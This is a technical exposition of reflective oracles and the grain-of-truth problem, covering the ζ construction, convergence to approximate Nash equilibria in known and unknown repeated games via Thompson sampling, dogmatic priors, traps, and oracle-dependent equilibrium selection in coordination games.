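Suppose the weights sum to 0.6 and a program draws each strategy with a probability equal to its weight. Each draw then has a 40% chance of running forever, and the program must draw again after every rejection. If the weighted sum of the strategies' probabilities for the history is *m*, the program reaches an answer with probability *m*/(0.4 + *m*). After ten rounds of coin tosses, *m* might be about 0.0006, so the program would answer only about 0.15% of the time. The oracle would have to supply almost the whole forecast, and its contribution need not reflect the evidence.

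Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2015 proof does not extend to such weights. A comment on *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, a LessWrong forum post written while the 2015 paper was in preparation, makes the same point.

Calculating the forecast directly fails for another reason. The probability of the next action is the mixture's probability of the history followed by that action, divided by its probability of the history alone. With simplicity weights, a program can approximate both numbers only from below. If its first estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the ratio is 0.5. If the second estimate later rises to 0.08, the ratio falls to 0.25, but the program may already have output the action with probability 0.5 and cannot undo that.

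### A program that divides by its own forecast

Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program called Q, which divides by the probability that its own completion gave to the history so far. Q can estimate that probability from both above and below.

1. Q obtains a copy of its own description, which Kleene's theorem allows.
2. Q queries the oracle about its own completed forecasts in earlier rounds and multiplies the probabilities they gave to the actual moves. It finds each forecast by binary search and never runs itself.
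3. For each action, Q takes every strategy's probability for the history followed by that action, multiplies it by the strategy's weight and adds up the results. It divides this sum by the number from step 2 and outputs the action with the resulting probability.

Q's estimates of the sum in step 3 can only rise, and Q can compute the divisor to any accuracy. Q can therefore also compute rising estimates that converge to the fraction, which is enough for a program to output an action with that probability. These probabilities may sum to less than one, in which case Q sometimes runs forever. The oracle completes Q to a proper strategy, which Wyeth and colleagues call ζ.

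The table works through two rounds with only two strategies, "always cooperate" with weight 0.2 and a fair coin with weight 0.4. It assumes that the oracle divides the missing probability equally between the two actions.

| | Q outputs "cooperate" | Q outputs "defect" | Q never answers | ζ's forecast of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Round 2, after cooperation | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

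In round 2, the weighted sum for two cooperative moves is 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.3. Q divides this by 0.6, the probability that ζ gave to the first move, and gets 0.5. After the first move, ζ gives the second a probability of 0.667, so it gives the two moves together a probability of 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.4, which is more than the weighted sum.

The general proof follows the same steps. Completion never lowers the probability of an action, so

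ζ(history, action) ≥ ζ(history) × (weighted sum for history and action) / ζ(history).

The two factors ζ(history) cancel, so the probability ζ gives any history is at least the weighted sum. That sum is at least *w* times the history's probability under any strategy with weight *w*, so ζ dominates every strategy in the class. The first inequality also ensures that Q's probabilities never sum to more than one.

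ζ is the completion of a program with the oracle, so it is also on the list, and its mixture gives some weight to ζ itself. This causes no infinite regress, because estimating ζ's forecasts only requires queries about Q.

If the weights sum to one, Q always answers and ζ is exactly the Bayesian mixture, but if they sum to less, ζ may differ from it. In the example, a Bayesian who first rescaled the two weights to sum to one would forecast cooperation with probability 0.75 in round 2, while ζ gives 0.667. The ln(1/*w*) bound still holds, because it requires only dominance.

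Leike and colleagues had already divided by a completed forecast in 2016, when they built a mixture over environments. Wyeth and colleagues write that construction as an explicit program and apply it to opponents' strategies. Their result does not depend on using weights that sum to less than one, and Q would be unnecessary with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With Q, the same class also works with the simplicity priors used for universal agents.

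### Convergence in any computable repeated game

Suppose each player in a repeated game believes that every opponent independently plays ζ. The player knows the rules and its own payoffs, so a program with the oracle can estimate the probabilities the player assigns to future events. The player therefore has a best response in the class, and plays it.

Each opponent's actual strategy is then on the list with some positive weight. The player therefore assigns every history at least that weight times its true probability, or the product of the weights if there are several opponents. If two opponents' strategies each have weight 1/8, the product is 1/64. Absolute continuity follows, and so does the conclusion of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues state this conclusion for every repeated game with computable payoffs. For every ε > 0, with probability one, play is ε-like an ε-Nash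 equilibrium of the repeated game from some round on.

The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or assume that their opponents are rational. They also don't have to start from the same weights, since any belief built in this way dominates the whole class. Ann and Bob's priors in the prisoner's dilemma failed within three rounds because each excluded the other's strategy. ζ includes both strategies because they are computable. However, the players must share the oracle, which is a strong assumption.

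The theorem doesn't give a convergence time. If the shortest description of an opponent's strategy has 1,000 bits, its simplicity weight is 2^−1000 and the bound on the player's excess log-loss is about 693 nats. Against an opponent who never randomises, this bound allows up to 1,000 wrong guesses.

Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in matching pennies, players who discount the future steeply will come close to tossing fair coins, which is the game's only equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's result about play over a fixed number of rounds implies the same for any discount factor.

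As in the one-round game, a player randomizes only if its two actions have exactly equal value. Both players' probabilities of heads approach 1/2, so exact ties must occur in every sufficiently late round. In an early round, the players would look predictable if their priors favoured one move, and each would then exploit any pattern it expected from the other.

### What the 2016 paper left out

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike and colleagues had already claimed convergence in known repeated games, writing that Kalai and Lehrer's result "immediately implies" it, given the paper's class of environments. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, that paper focused on unknown games and did not "fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It gave no proof that the theorem's conditions hold and never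 explicitly constructed the class of strategies. Leike and colleagues also wrote that every player must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

The 2016 paper also differs in its conclusion, which is that each player's strategy eventually becomes an ε-best response to the others' actual strategies. Wyeth and colleagues use the weaker conclusion of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which concerns only the resulting play.

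### A strategy with no pure version

Nachbar proved that in matching pennies and many other games, no class of strategies can be learnable, consistent and pure while satisfying caution and symmetry. The reflective-oracle class is learnable because ζ dominates every strategy in it, and consistent because it contains exact best responses. Wyeth and colleagues say that it satisfies caution and symmetry because it is closed under any change a program can make to a strategy, such as exchanging heads and tails.

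It must therefore violate purity, which requires every randomising strategy to have a pure version. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy with no pure version. It uses a numbered list of all programs, *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on. In round *t*, it queries the oracle on whether *T*ₜ would output 1 with probability above 1/2 after the current history, then plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

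Any pure strategy in the class is carried out by some program on the list, say program 500. In round 500, the diagonal strategy is certain to take the opposite action, whatever the history. It therefore gives probability zero to the pure strategy's action in that round, so the pure strategy can't be a pure version of it. The diagonal strategy thus has no pure version in the class. By the same argument, the class also fails the weaker purity condition of Nachbar's 1997 theorem, which let the minimum probability vary.

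The diagonal strategy is itself on the list. When it reaches its own number, it queries its own action and plays the opposite of the answer, like the self-contradicting program, so it plays each action with probability 1/2 in that round.

A program cannot fully remove the randomness by estimating a strategy's probabilities and always choosing the likelier action, because its estimates come from the oracle, whose answer is random when a threshold equals the cutoff. Any rule that picks one action at low probabilities and the other at high ones has a borderline case, where its choice is also random.

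Nachbar's evil-twin argument still applies to the pure strategies in the class. Each has an evil twin to which ζ gives positive probability, so no pure strategy in the class is a best response to ζ in matching pennies. The best responses in the class therefore have to randomise after some histories. This explains why Leike and colleagues found that deterministic optimal strategies exist but are usually outside the class.

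### Countably many payoff tables

Foster and Young's theorem allows exceptions with total probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and gives every member positive weight, so it cannot include payoffs adjusted by arbitrary real numbers. Their convergence theorem covers only computable payoffs, which fall within the exceptions, so both theorems can be true.

This settles the logical question, but it doesn't explain how a player's two actions come to have exactly equal values round after round. Wyeth and colleagues give an informal argument but no theorem. The mixture includes programs that never produce an output after certain histories, and the oracle can choose how to complete them. They argue that this gives the oracle enough influence over the mixture's forecasts to make the two values equal.

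In Foster and Young's example with prizes, B is indifferent only if it forecasts heads with probability 200/401, or about 0.4988. Suppose B cares only about the current round, and the programs that answer have 98% of the current weight and together forecast heads with probability 0.495. The oracle can then make B's forecast exactly 200/401 by completing the other programs, which have the remaining 2%, so that they play heads about 68% of the time.

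Wyeth and colleagues do not show that the programs that never answer always keep enough weight for such adjustments. The convergence proof doesn't need this, because it relies only on dominance and on the class containing best responses. For matching pennies, the theorem implies that the ties occur, so the informal argument is only about where they come from.

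## Thompson sampling players in an unknown game

The convergence theorem for repeated games assumes that each player knows the rules and its own payoffs and sees every move. Without these assumptions, a player sees only its own actions and, after each one, an observation and a payoff between 0 and 1. It may not know how many other players there are, or whether there are any. The game also need not repeat. It can be a single endless game whose rules depend on everything that has happened so far.

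Leike and colleagues designed their 2016 solution for this setting, and Wyeth and colleagues later gave fuller proofs. Bayesian players who best-respond to their beliefs can fail here even when their priors contain a grain of truth, so both versions use players who explore more.

### Environments instead of opponents

Each of the player's hypotheses is now a whole environment, which takes the player's history and next action and gives probabilities for the next observation and payoff. The class contains every environment that a program with access to the reflective oracle can implement. If a program sometimes fails to produce an output, the oracle completes its probabilities, as it does for strategies.

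Suppose a player faces two opponents in a computable game. A single program can contain the rules and both opponents' programs, and find the probabilities of the player's next observation and payoff by summing over everything the opponents might have seen and done. After any finite history this sum has finitely many terms, so a program with the oracle can estimate it to any accuracy. The player's subjective environment is therefore in the class, with positive prior weight. This holds even if the opponents are learning players whose beliefs range over the same class, as long as programs with the oracle can carry out their strategies.

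The same oracle must complete programs for strategies, which output actions, and programs for environments, which output observations and payoffs. If it could complete only programs that output actions, no program could list all the environments in the class. Wyeth and colleagues use an oracle that assigns a program's missing probability only to outputs of the right type.

A hypothesis does not distinguish the opponents from the rules of the game, so it can describe opponents who collude with each other or even with the game. A player who knows more at the start can use a narrower class of hypotheses that combines a list of possible games with the list of strategies.

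### Perfect predictions and a bad choice

Suppose a player can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.5 in every round, or leave and never return. Leaving in fact gives a reward of 1 in every round, but the player's prior gives this a probability of only 40%, and gives 60% to receiving 0 forever after leaving. If we scale total reward so that receiving 1 in every round is worth 1, the player expects 0.5 from staying and 0.4 from leaving, so it stays.

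Both hypotheses predict a payoff of 0.5 for a player who stays, so their weights remain at 60% and 40%. The player faces the same choice in every round, so it never leaves. Its prior contains a grain of truth and it perfectly predicts everything it sees, but it earns half of what it could.

The player would try leaving if it thought it could come back. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trial that it could abandon after one bad round would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67. The player stays because it believes a mistake would be permanent, and this belief can keep it from leaving even when it is false.

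Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a prior of this kind can hold a universal agent to almost any behaviour. They start with any computable strategy and any mixture over AIXI's class of environments. They add a hypothesis that the world behaves exactly as the mixture predicts while the agent follows the strategy, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

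For example, suppose the new hypothesis has weight 20/21 and the original mixture has weight 1/21. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the strategy, so its experience never changes their weights. Departing from the strategy has an expected value of at most 1/21, because its value is 0 under the new hypothesis and at most 1 under the mixture. The agent therefore follows the strategy as long as it expects a value above 0.05 from doing so. Every environment in the original class still has positive weight.

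The strategy can perform poorly. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and the strategy gets only every third bit right. An agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior earns 1/3 a round on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the current round succeeds at this task, because the threat of lasting punishment cannot deter it.

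A bad prior adds at most ln(1/*w*) nats to a predictor's total log loss, but there is no comparable limit on the harm it can do to an agent that chooses actions. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than later ones has to start collecting them before it has learned much, so it relies on its prior, and without exploration it never corrects the prior's biases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an earlier conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved it, and dogmatic priors are a particularly clear counterexample.

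### Dogmatic players in matching pennies

Leike and colleagues apply the construction to matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two rounds in three and the mismatcher wins one.

Each player has a dogmatic prior for its own strategy, and neither knows that it is playing matching pennies. A player would deviate only if it expected to earn less than some small amount, and both expect to keep earning far more, so neither ever deviates. Their forecasts of their own payoffs become accurate. But play never approaches an equilibrium, because the matcher could win every round by always playing heads, and the mismatcher could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

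A mismatcher who knew the rules would not accept this, because tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average whatever the matcher does, which is better than a third.

This also explains why Kalai and Lehrer's proof doesn't carry over. Their proof changes the opponents' strategies so that they respond to a deviation as the deviating player expected. In matching pennies, no strategy for the matcher can make the mismatcher lose every round regardless of how the mismatcher plays. The mismatcher's prior over environments allows it to expect such losses, but no opponent in the actual game could cause them.

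### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling adds the missing exploration. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. In general environments, it works as follows.

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Play the best strategy for that environment for a fixed stretch of rounds.
3. Update the weights on everything seen so far, and return to step 1.

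Each stretch lasts for one effective horizon, the number of rounds after which only a fraction ε of the total discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weight remaining after *k* rounds is 0.9^*k*. This first falls below 0.1 at *k* = 22, so the effective horizon for ε = 0.1 is 22 rounds. The algorithm requires ε to shrink towards zero during the game, so the stretches lengthen to 44 rounds for ε = 0.01 and 66 for ε = 0.001.

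In the earlier example, a Thompson sampling player has a 40% chance of drawing the hypothesis that leaving gives a reward of 1, and if it does, it leaves. If it draws the other hypothesis, it stays for a while, learns nothing, and draws again with the same probabilities. The chance that it has not left after ten draws is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

A player with the dogmatic prior above draws a hypothesis other than the threatening one about once in 21 draws. Some of these draws lead it to depart from the strategy, and a single positive payoff after a departure permanently refutes the threat.

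Some discoveries take many moves in a row, so the player has to follow the hypothesis it draws for many rounds before drawing again. Suppose a reward lies ten moves away and the hypothesis that it exists has weight 0.4. If the player drew again every round, the probability of drawing that hypothesis ten times in a row would be only about 0.0001.

### Asymptotic optimality

At any time, a player's shortfall is the difference between the highest expected payoff it could obtain from then on if it knew its environment and the expected payoff its strategy will obtain. A strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the class. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling has this property for any countable class in which the true environment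 has positive weight.

The proof starts from the fact that the weights converge as evidence accumulates. Almost all the weight ends up on finitely many environments, including the true one, and each of these keeps at least some minimum weight. Their predictions of what will happen to the player if it keeps playing as it does also come to agree.

Two environments can predict the same results for the player's own play but different results for strategies it never tries, and this is where Bayes-optimal play can fail. But a Thompson sampling player might follow the best strategy for any of the surviving environments. Suppose each of these has a weight of at least 0.1. The player then has at least a 0.01 chance of drawing any given one twice in a row, and so of following its best strategy for the whole of the next horizon. If two environments' predictions for that strategy differed by 0.01, their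 predictions for the player's actual play would differ by at least 0.0001. So if the difference for actual play vanishes, the difference for that strategy must vanish too.

It follows that the player does well with whatever environment it draws. Suppose each environment's best strategy earns the same amount, to within 0.01, in the drawn environment as in the true one. The true environment's best strategy then earns at most 0.01 less in the drawn environment, where the drawn environment's best strategy earns at least as much. The player uses this second strategy, which earns at most 0.01 less in the true environment than in the drawn one, so the player falls at most 0.02 short of the best possible.

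Asymptotic optimality in mean does not rule out occasional mistakes late in the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a player can earn 1/2 a round by staying put, or take a two-move detour that earns nothing. Under hypothesis *k*, the detour leads to something better from round *k* on, but in truth it never does. However often the player tries the detour, infinitely many hypotheses with larger *k* remain possible, so with probability one it keeps trying forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, completing the detour after the first move is worth 0.045 less than turning back. The average gap still goes to zero because these attempts become less and less likely.

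### From one player to an equilibrium

The result for games follows quickly. Each player's subjective environment belongs to the class, so if all players use Thompson sampling, each player's expected gap goes to zero. The gap is never negative, and Markov's inequality therefore gives

probability that the gap is at least ε ≤ expected gap / ε.

If the expected gap has fallen to 0.001, for example, the probability that a player is 0.05 or more short of its best response is at most 2%. With three such players, the probability that any of them falls that short is at most 6%. For every ε > 0, the probability that a given player is playing an ε-best response therefore tends to 1. So does the probability that all of them are, in which case their strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

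*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* states this theorem for every game that a program with the oracle can run, and Leike proves it in his thesis. The theorem applies to any oracle-computable strategies that are asymptotically optimal in mean. Wyeth and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In both versions, the right oracle also makes the strategies limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely, but without a known bound on the error.

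The argument requires Thompson sampling to be oracle-computable, since otherwise the players' strategies would fall outside one another's hypotheses. A strategy must give the probability of the next action from the history alone, but Thompson sampling also depends on which environment it last drew. Wyeth and colleagues remove this dependence by inferring the draw from the player's own moves.

Suppose that at the last draw two hypotheses had equal weight. The best strategy for the first always cooperates, and the best strategy for the second cooperates with probability 1/2. If the player has acted once since then and cooperated, the probability that it drew the first hypothesis is 2/3. It should cooperate next with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. A program with the oracle can estimate every quantity in this calculation, so it can play the Thompson sampling strategy.

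### Why the weights must sum to one

In known games, the prior weights may sum to less than one, because the oracle can complete the resulting forecast. But Thompson sampling has to draw a particular environment. If the weights sum to less than one, a draw may never finish, and the player would never move again.

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights would solve the problem, but a program may be unable to compute that sum. The oracle could instead complete each weight separately by answering queries about a program that outputs 1 with that probability and otherwise runs forever. But a weight of 0.2 could then become anything from 0.2 to 1, and there is no known guarantee that the completed weights would sum to one.

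Wyeth and colleagues therefore require weights that sum to one and that a program with the oracle can estimate to any accuracy. This requirement excludes the standard simplicity weights. According to the 2016 paper, the missing weight "turns out to be unimportant", which is true for the mixture's forecasts but not for drawing a hypothesis.

### Known and unknown games compared

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
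|---|---|---|
| Each player sees | Every move, and knows its own payoffs | Its own actions, observations and payoffs |
| Games covered | Repeated games with computable payoffs | All computable games, repeated or not |
| How players act | Best response to the whole mixture | Thompson sampling |
| Prior weights | May sum to less than one | Must sum to one |
| Result | With probability one, play resembles that of an ε-equilibrium from some round on | The probability that each player plays an ε-best response tends to 1 |

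The result for unknown games constrains the players' strategies more than the theorem for known games, which allows two players to cooperate unconditionally because each wrongly expects the other to punish a defection, although neither strategy is close to a best response to the other. Thompson sampling players can't remain in this position because one of them would eventually sample the hypothesis that the other never retaliates, and would test it.

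The result for unknown games is weaker in that it makes failures unlikely in any given late round but doesn't guarantee that they eventually stop.

### Traps

A player that walks into a trap can still be asymptotically optimal. The gap is the difference between what the player earns and the best it could earn from its present position, so if nothing it does can help, every action is optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper on Thompson sampling, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it might contain "hidden treasure". In the earlier example, if leaving really did yield 0 forever, the Thompson sampling player would still leave sooner or later, and it would still be asymptotically optimal under the theorem.

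Opponents can also be traps. Suppose a Thompson sampling player meets a grim-trigger player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and one of its hypotheses is that the opponent always cooperates. As long as both cooperate, the evidence fits that hypothesis perfectly, so its weight never falls below its prior value. The player will eventually draw this hypothesis and defect, and the opponent will then defect forever. Constant defection becomes the player's best response, and it ends up in an equilibrium where it gets 1 a round instead of the 3 it got in the cooperative equilibrium.

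One reply is to consider only recoverable environments. An environment is recoverable if the lasting loss from any early behaviour, however bad, shrinks to zero for a player who then switches to the optimal strategy. Regret is the total undiscounted payoff that a player loses over the first *m* rounds compared with the best strategy for those rounds. Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, under mild conditions on the discounting, Thompson sampling's regret per round goes to zero as *m* grows.

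Recoverability is a strong requirement when the discount factor is constant, because the loss from a mistake must shrink to zero as the game goes on. If recovering takes five rounds without reward, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 loses up to 41% of its remaining value, however late in the game the mistake happens. The condition is easier to meet with a discount function whose effective horizon grows over time, because five rounds then matter less and less. But a grim-trigger opponent punishes forever under any discounting, so the reply doesn't cover games with permanent punishments.

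### The cost of exploring

Thompson sampling can also waste many rounds before it becomes optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a class of slot machines with many arms. The first arm always pays slightly less than 1, one unknown arm pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the first arm pays 0.99 and the unknown arm is equally likely to be any of 100 candidates. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal player pulls the first arm forever and gives up 0.01 a round. The Thompson sampling player tries the candidates one by one, picking about 50 wrong ones on average before the right one. If it plays each candidate for 22 rounds, it earns nothing for roughly 1,100 rounds to gain 0.01 a round afterwards.

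The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. For any ε, the probability of falling ε short tends to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long it takes to drop below a given level. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for a class this large, and suggest looking for them in narrower classes.

### Situations that never arise

A player may also never learn how to act after histories that do not occur. When the players know one another's programs, the oracle gives them a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy is optimal after every history. Thompson sampling players generally don't reach one. The 2016 paper calls their weaker form of equilibrium unavoidable, because a player who doesn't know the game cannot learn about parts of it that it never encounters.

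More exploration would help with some of these histories. BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore, sometimes acts to gain as much information as possible. It can learn to predict the results of strategies it does not follow, whereas Thompson sampling explores only strategies that are optimal under some hypothesis. But BayesExp requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the number of rounds played. Leike and Hutter also object that it must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

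Later work has clarified the conditions of the 2016 theorem without strengthening its conclusion. Wyeth and colleagues' version still gives no convergence rate and still counts a trapped player as optimal. Strategies that never randomise cannot make the gap itself go to zero with probability one, and the paper on Thompson sampling leaves open whether any randomising strategy can. It conjectures that Thompson sampling could do so by drawing a new environment in every round, under strong assumptions about discounting.

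## A coordination game whose outcome depends on the oracle

Under the convergence theorems, players with a reflective oracle approach an equilibrium, but the theorems don't determine which one when there are several. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but a coordination game, where two players each choose A or B and both want to make the same choice, has more than one.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
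|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer meeting at A, but a player who expects the other to choose B does better with B. The game has three equilibria, in which both players choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3. In the last case, choosing A gives an expected payoff of 2 × 1/3 and choosing B gives 1 × 2/3, so each player is indifferent and expects 2/3. Both players do worse than in either of the other equilibria because they miss each other four times in nine.

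### Three sets of consistent answers

Suppose two of the payoff-maximising machines from the one-round games play this game, with payoffs halved so that they lie between 0 and 1. Each machine queries the oracle on whether its comparison program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and plays A if so. If the other machine plays A with probability *a*, then playing A gives an expected payoff of *a* and playing B gives (1 − *a*)/2. The comparison program therefore outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3*a*)/4, which is above 1/2 exactly when *a* is above 1/3.

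| Each machine's probability of A | Comparison program's probability of outputting 1 | Oracle's answer to each query | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| 0 | 1/4 | No | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | Yes with probability 1/3 | 2/3 |

The answers in the three rows are the only consistent ones. If Row played A with probability above 1/3, the oracle would have to answer yes to Column, and then yes to Row. If Row played A with probability below 1/3, the oracle would have to answer no to both.

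The forum post *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that the average of two reflective oracles need not be reflective. In the coordination game, averaging the first two rows gives an oracle that answers yes half the time. Each comparison program would then output 1 with probability 5/8, so a reflective oracle would always answer yes.

A small change in a game can also force a large change in the oracle. Suppose each player receives a bonus *b* for choosing A (a fee if *b* is negative), whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is for both to choose B if *b* is below −2, and for both to choose A if *b* is above 1. Between these values all three kinds of equilibrium exist, and in the mixed one each player chooses A with probability (1 − *b*)/3, which falls as the bonus rises. Any rule that assigns an oracle to every value of *b* must therefore jump somewhere between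 −2 and 1. According to the post, such jumps make decision problems with reflective oracles harder to analyse.

### From two queries to a full oracle

Each row of the table must also fit into a complete set of answers about every program. The existence proof lets us fix some answers and fill in the rest. Wyeth and colleagues explain when the fixed answers stay correct, in an argument they call reflectivity on subsets.

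The argument starts from a closed set of programs, which query the oracle only about one another. Suppose we fix correct answers to all queries about these programs. Their behaviour can't depend on the answers to other queries, so the fixed answers remain correct and the whole oracle is reflective. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

In the coordination game, the closed set contains the two machines and their two comparison programs. The machines query the oracle only about the comparison programs, which only run the game and the other machine. For the second row, we set the cutoff of each comparison program to 1/4 and the probability that each machine plays A to 0. The argument then gives a reflective oracle with which both machines play B. The same argument works for the other two rows.

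If two other machines play a game with the same payoffs but have slightly different code, their queries concern different programs and form a separate closed set. The same oracle can therefore lead the first pair to A and the second pair to B.

The machines' programs and payoffs are the same in every case, so the theory predicts only that they will play some equilibrium.

### Programs that never answer

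The oracle's freedom in completing programs that never answer also matters to players who start with a prior over all programs.

How the oracle completes programs that never produce an output can determine how a repeated coordination game begins. Suppose Row cares only about the current round, and the programs that do produce an output have 70% of its prior weight and together forecast A with probability 0.3. They contribute 0.21 to Row's forecast of A. The other programs have the remaining 30%. If the oracle completes them all as "always A", Row expects A with probability 0.51 and plays A. If it completes them all as "always B", the forecast stays at 0.21, below the 1/3 Row needs to play A, so Row plays B.

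The same freedom makes every probability measure computable with some reflective oracle, because the cutoffs of a program that runs forever can equal the probabilities of any measure. The cutoffs can also encode the halting problem. If the cutoff for input *n* is 1 when the *n*th ordinary program halts and 0 when it doesn't, a single query at the threshold 1/2 determines whether that program halts.

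No single oracle makes every measure computable, because there are only countably many programs and uncountably many measures. For any given oracle, we can construct a missing measure. We list all the programs and build a sequence of zeros and ones, choosing the *n*th symbol so that the *n*th completed program gives it probability at most 1/2. No program on the list gives the whole sequence probability one, so the measure that does is not in the oracle's class. If two players use different oracles, a strategy in one player's class may therefore not be in the other's.

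### What every reflective oracle can compute

The classes do overlap. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if an ordinary program can estimate a measure's probabilities to any accuracy, then some single program produces that measure with every reflective oracle. This program estimates the probability of the history followed by each possible symbol, divides by the probability of the history, and samples the next symbol from the resulting distribution.

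The only difficulty is when the history has probability zero. The program may then run forever, since no finite estimate can show that a number is exactly zero, and different oracles may complete it differently. But this changes only what follows such a history, so the measure stays the same.

Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other measures are computable with every reflective oracle. Their result doesn't settle this, because such a measure might need a different program for each oracle.

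A comment on the forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* states that there are "low" reflective oracles, which would limit what these other measures could be. Another comment there explains that an oracle is low if the halting problem for programs that consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low oracle can't solve the ordinary halting problem. If the first comment is right, no measure that encodes the halting problem is computable with every reflective oracle, although some reflective oracles can compute such a measure.

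### Players with different oracles

Suppose Row consults an oracle that would lead both machines to play A if they shared it, while Column consults one that would lead both to play B. Row plays A, Column plays B, and both earn 0. Each machine chose the best action according to its own oracle, but a reflective oracle's answers are reliable only for programs that consult that same oracle.

In some games it makes no difference whether the players share an oracle. In one-round matching pennies, every reflective oracle must answer 1 to both machines' queries with probability 1/2, so two machines with different oracles still play the equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, as the coordination game does, sharing an oracle also ensures that the players choose the same one.

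In a repeated game, learning can make up for some of the difference. If Column always plays B, Row can learn this with any oracle, because "always B" is an ordinary computable strategy. But if Column is a Bayesian player with a different oracle, its strategy may lie outside the class of strategies Row considers. Row then has no guarantee that its forecasts will improve.

Giving each player a separate oracle doesn't avoid the problem, even if all the oracles are accurate. Wyeth and colleagues consider separate oracles for players with different sets of actions, and observe that the oracles would have to answer queries about one another consistently. They instead use a single oracle that handles all the action sets.

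They call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is "hard to see" how to justify it for people in general. But they think something like a reflective oracle is "at least distantly plausible" as a model of human reasoning, since a program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely. People should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as they do, and because that power is limited, their reasoning about one another's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it stops. This argument supports using an oracle, but it doesn't explain why two people's reasoning would stop in the same place.

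Wyeth and colleagues suggest some cases where sharing an oracle is more reasonable. An agent that predicts its own actions can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, without a second party having to agree. As long as the environment is in the agent's hypothesis class, it doesn't need to consult the oracle. More speculatively, they mention members of a common culture and parts of a single mind as other cases.

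A common culture could explain why two players both choose A if it has a convention for that game. But the assumption requires the players to agree on the answers to every query, including those about games that nobody has played and programs that never halt.

One can object that this approach moves the coordination problem into the oracle. Sandroni and Werlang had described Kalai and Lehrer's condition as a coordination assumption. The reflective-oracle players meet that condition without agreeing on their priors, but only because they agree on an oracle before the game starts. In the coordination game, the oracle alone determines whether they earn 2, 1 or 2/3.

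The construction still does more than assume an equilibrium. Players with a shared oracle can begin a repeated game without knowing one another's strategies or payoffs, and a single assumption covers all computable repeated games. So the objection seems right about the choice among equilibria, but it doesn't make the convergence theorem empty.

### Choosing the oracle by the players' payoffs

If the oracle determines the equilibrium, one could look for a better oracle. Garrabrant (2017) proposed this in *Cooperative Oracles*, based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each program comes with a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its code. The aim is to select a Pareto optimal reflective oracle, meaning that no other reflective oracle makes some program better off without making another worse off.

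This criterion rules out nothing when applied to all programs at once, because for every program with a utility function there is another with the opposite utility function. In the coordination game, some program's utility is minus the players' total payoff. Moving both players from B to A would make this program worse off, so the oracle that leads them to B also counts as Pareto optimal.

Garrabrant therefore uses a stratified version, which ignores programs that the players' programs don't depend on. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about the other's output, directly or through a chain of such queries. Row and Column depend on each other but not on the spectator, so the criterion selects A. Garrabrant calls this notion of dependence "clunky" because it is based on which queries a program makes, not on how its output varies with the answers.

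The criterion applies only to choosing among reflective oracles, so the programs still do what their code specifies. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, every reflective oracle leads payoff-maximising machines to defect, so the criterion can't make them cooperate. It does affect players who each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent for them, and under a cooperative oracle it is 1.

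Pareto optimality doesn't always single out one equilibrium. If A gave Row a payoff of 2 and Column a payoff of 1, and B did the reverse, both equilibria would be Pareto optimal, and the players would still need to share an oracle to agree on one.

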